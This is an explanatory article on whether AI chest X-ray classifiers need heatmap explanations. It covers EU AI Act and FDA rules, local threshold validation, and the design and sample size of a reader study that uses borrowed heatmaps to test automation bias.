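None of the main rules and guidance discussed here requires a heatmap. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a consensus guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries, comes closest to recommending one. Two of its 30 recommendations concern explainability. They advise developers to first ask doctors and other users whether the tool needs explanations and, if so, what kind and for what purpose. Developers are then advised to use computational methods to test whether the explanations are correct, and afterwards to measure how they affect users' satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance.

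Lekadir and colleagues mention heatmaps for clinicians only as an example, though they also give AI diagnosis as an example of a task for which explanations are critical. They list overreliance and an unreasonable rise in confidence among the risks to check. Their guideline rates defining the need for explanations as "highly recommended" but evaluating them only as "recommended", even for tools ready for clinical use. Heatmaps are easy to add and hard to validate, so evaluating them seems to deserve the higher rating. Ghassemi co-authored both the guideline and the paper by Afroogh and colleagues. The two positions are compatible insofar as the guideline lets a developer conclude that a tool needs no explanation.

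Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. A heatmap might help a maker meet these requirements, but one that made false positives more convincing would work against Article 14.

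These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, changed that timetable and, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) had reported the same date for medical devices when negotiators reached agreement in May.

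The duties may change again before 2028. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product legislation already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would make them the main framework for AI devices (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). MedTech Europe, the industry's association, wanted the Omnibus to set a single set of requirements, but the Council succeeded in keeping parallel duties under both laws. The association now sees the revision as the way to resolve this.

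The Omnibus also changed the AI literacy duty for organizations that use AI, including hospitals. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the earlier text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. It would be sensible to include a short lesson on false positives with convincing heatmaps.

In June 2024, the US FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, makers should give users clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The principles are not binding, and makers can choose the form of any explanation.

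### What products display

US device regulations define categories of radiology software partly by what it shows. Triage software moves urgent films up the reading list and notifies a doctor, but by definition it does not mark a location on the original image. Detection software directs the doctor's attention to suspicious parts of the image. Some cleared products therefore show no location, so a heatmap can't be a general requirement for selling AI that reads chest X-rays.

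Products that do mark the film use different formats. According to the FDA's summary, Chest-CAD, from the US company Imagen, draws boxes around suspicious regions and sorts them into eight categories, such as lungs, pleura and bone. Insight CXR, from the South Korean company Lunit, shows a score for each finding with a coloured map or outline. A doctor can't tell from either format how the software produced the mark. The mark could be a post-hoc explanation of the score or a separate prediction by a network that learned from radiologists' markings. A hospital should ask the maker which it is, because the maker should support an explanation with tests of faithfulness and a predicted location with tests against radiologists.

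### Local films first

A hospital should make sure the classifier is properly adjusted before testing a heatmap on it. It should start by collecting consecutive X-rays from the kind of patients doctors will use the classifier on. A panel that knows each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and how their illness progressed should then decide who had pneumonia.

These films let the hospital re-tune the threshold for a flag. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 patients with pneumonia:

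n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61.5

At a prevalence of 5%, the hospital would need about 1,240 films to find them. It would need the same number of new films to check the chosen threshold, because a threshold usually performs better on the films used to choose it than on others. If the maker has fixed the threshold, the hospital should take the results to the maker instead of changing the setting itself.

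A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag about 335 of the 2,480 films, 99 correctly and 236 falsely. The hospital can use these flags to check whether the classifier is right more often when its confidence score is higher. It sorts the flags by score, divides them into three equal groups and counts how many are right in each. Seeing the score would help doctors judge a flag if, for example, 15% were right in the lowest group, 25% in the middle and 49% in the highest, but not if about 30% were right in every group. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence predicted errors better than heatmap placement did, so if the score proves useful, a heatmap has to improve on it.

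The hospital should also ask the maker for results from the random-weights and deletion tests, or have its own engineers run them if they have access to the network. If a heatmap fails, it is not worth running a reader study to evaluate it as an explanation.

### Four ways to show the same film

The reader study compares four conditions: no AI, the flag and score alone, the flag and score with the heatmap, and the flag and score with an uninformative heatmap. For the last condition, the researchers can use a heatmap from another patient whom the classifier flagged for pneumonia, which looks just as professional but contains no information about the film being read. The main outcome is how often doctors diagnose pneumonia on films that the classifier falsely flagged.

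The table shows two invented sets of results for that outcome.

| What doctors see | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Film and patient history | 15% | 15% |
| The same, with flag and score | 30% | 30% |
| The same, with flag, score and heatmap | 40% | 22% |
| The same, with flag, score and another patient's heatmap | 40% | 38% |

In both hospitals, the flag alone doubles the number of wrong diagnoses. At Hospital X, the real and borrowed heatmaps each add 10 points, which suggests that doctors find any patch of colour persuasive. At Hospital Y, the borrowed heatmap also persuades doctors, but the real one helps them reject false flags, so its content must be useful. Without the borrowed heatmaps, neither hospital could separate the effect of a heatmap's content from the effect of seeing colour.

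Each doctor should read a film only once, because she may remember it. The researchers can divide the films into four sets and rotate them, so that every doctor reads one set in each condition and every set appears in all four conditions. A set of 40 could contain 18 films with false flags, eight with true flags and 14 with none. About 31% of the flags would then be right, close to the 30% that doctors would see in practice. The two rates should be close because doctors may become more or less willing to accept flags as they learn how often the classifier is wrong. The researchers should use old films, so that no wrong answer affects a patient, and tell the doctors about the borrowed heatmaps afterwards.

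### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise in the acceptance of false flags from 30% to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of finding a rise of that size (the power) and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of independent decisions in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, this gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353. A common variant that pools the two rates gives 356, so the hospital needs about 355 judgments per condition. Twenty doctors who each judge 18 false flags per condition would supply 360.

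But decisions by the same doctor aren't independent, because some doctors diagnose pneumonia more readily than others. If each doctor worked in only one condition, the researchers would have to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per doctor and ρ is the correlation between them. With 18 decisions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.7. The requirement rises to about 960 decisions, or 54 doctors per condition and 216 in all.

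Rotating the sets avoids much of this increase, because a doctor who accepts flags readily does so in all four conditions. But doctors also differ in how much a heatmap sways them, and some films produce more convincing heatmaps than others. Rotation doesn't remove these differences, so 20 doctors and 72 false flags would probably be too few. The hospital can estimate the differences in a small pilot and simulate the full study before recruiting. Several hospitals with the same product could share the work, as long as each checks its own threshold.

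Finding "no significant difference" would not prove the heatmap safe. Even if acceptance were 30% both with and without it, 360 independent decisions per condition would leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way on the difference. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,375 decisions per condition. If the study can't rule out a rise the hospital would consider harmful, the safer choice is to leave the heatmap off by default.

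The hospital also has to count the additional true flags that doctors accept because of the heatmap. Suppose doctors who see the heatmap accept 90% of true flags instead of 80%, and 40% of false flags instead of 30%. Among 100 flags of which 30 are true, they would recognize three more pneumonias and accept seven more false positives. The heatmap would be worth showing only if recognizing one more pneumonia outweighed about 2.3 unnecessary diagnoses. On a ward where 77 of the 100 flags are true, doctors would recognize about eight more pneumonias and accept about two more false positives. Before it sees the results, the hospital should decide how many unnecessary diagnoses it would accept for each extra pneumonia recognized. It may reasonably show the heatmap on one ward and not on another.
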